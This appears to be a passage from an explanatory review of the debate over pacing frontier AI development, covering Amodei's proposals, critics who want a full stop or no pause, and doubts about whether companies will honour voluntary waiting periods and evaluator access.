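In his June essay, Amodei suggests removing some of the slow steps in drug approval. He thinks AI simulations may soon replace some of the experiments that regulators require, such as toxicity tests in several animal species. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept a simulation, because otherwise companies might spend years on unnecessary tests after the simulations start to work. Removing tests could shorten the delay much more than doing the same paperwork faster.

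The proposed ban on using recent models for AI research could give institutions a head start with these tools. AI Futures Project expects companies would often release a model to the public before they could use it in their own research. Under a nine-month rule, a regulator might have most of a year to use a model before its developer could use it to build the next one. Programmers at the company that doubled its output with AI needed about nine months to do so, even with unusually free access to the tools. A court or a benefits office would probably need longer.

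### Critics who want a stop, and critics who want no pause

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) argues that slowing down is not enough. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h, but revised this to 85 km/h when he learned of the 14-day wait. He calculates that if six more generations of models lead to disaster, six waits would delay it by 84 days. This is more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure because it assumes all progress stops during each wait. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do.

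Lifland also wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, but he sees the pause as a way to start negotiations with China. If those failed, he would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed. He expects learning to build superintelligence safely to take many years. If he is right, the slowest adaptation is scientific, and a pacing rule based on how long legislatures and regulators take to adapt could let AI development move far too fast, even with perfect measurements of those delays.

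Amodei rejects stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he expects great benefits from it. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) goes further and argues that a pause could end progress for a long time, because AI currently depends on enormous investment that relies on momentum and would be hard to restart once investors lost confidence. For wolajacy, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. On this view, a limit that is too strict could do harm long after it was supposed to end. The argument is much weaker against a wait of a few weeks, during which companies could keep selling their existing models.

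Others doubt that companies will slow themselves down. The Straits Times notes that Anthropic's 14 days are well below the 60 to 90 that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends, and that investors want new models. When Anthropic suggested global coordination to slow or pause AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less suspicious of Amodei's motives but still calls Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He agrees with Amodei that companies should face both regulation and lawsuits for the harm they cause.

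Companies can also abandon voluntary rules just when the rules begin to constrain them. The nonprofit evaluator METR has employee-like access to Anthropic, and it would need that access to check that the company was keeping to a waiting period. Readers of AI Futures Project's proposal objected that a company could withdraw such access just as an audit threatened to delay its next model. They contrasted this with banking, where the law guarantees examiners access that banks can't really refuse. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading AI company to admit evaluators.
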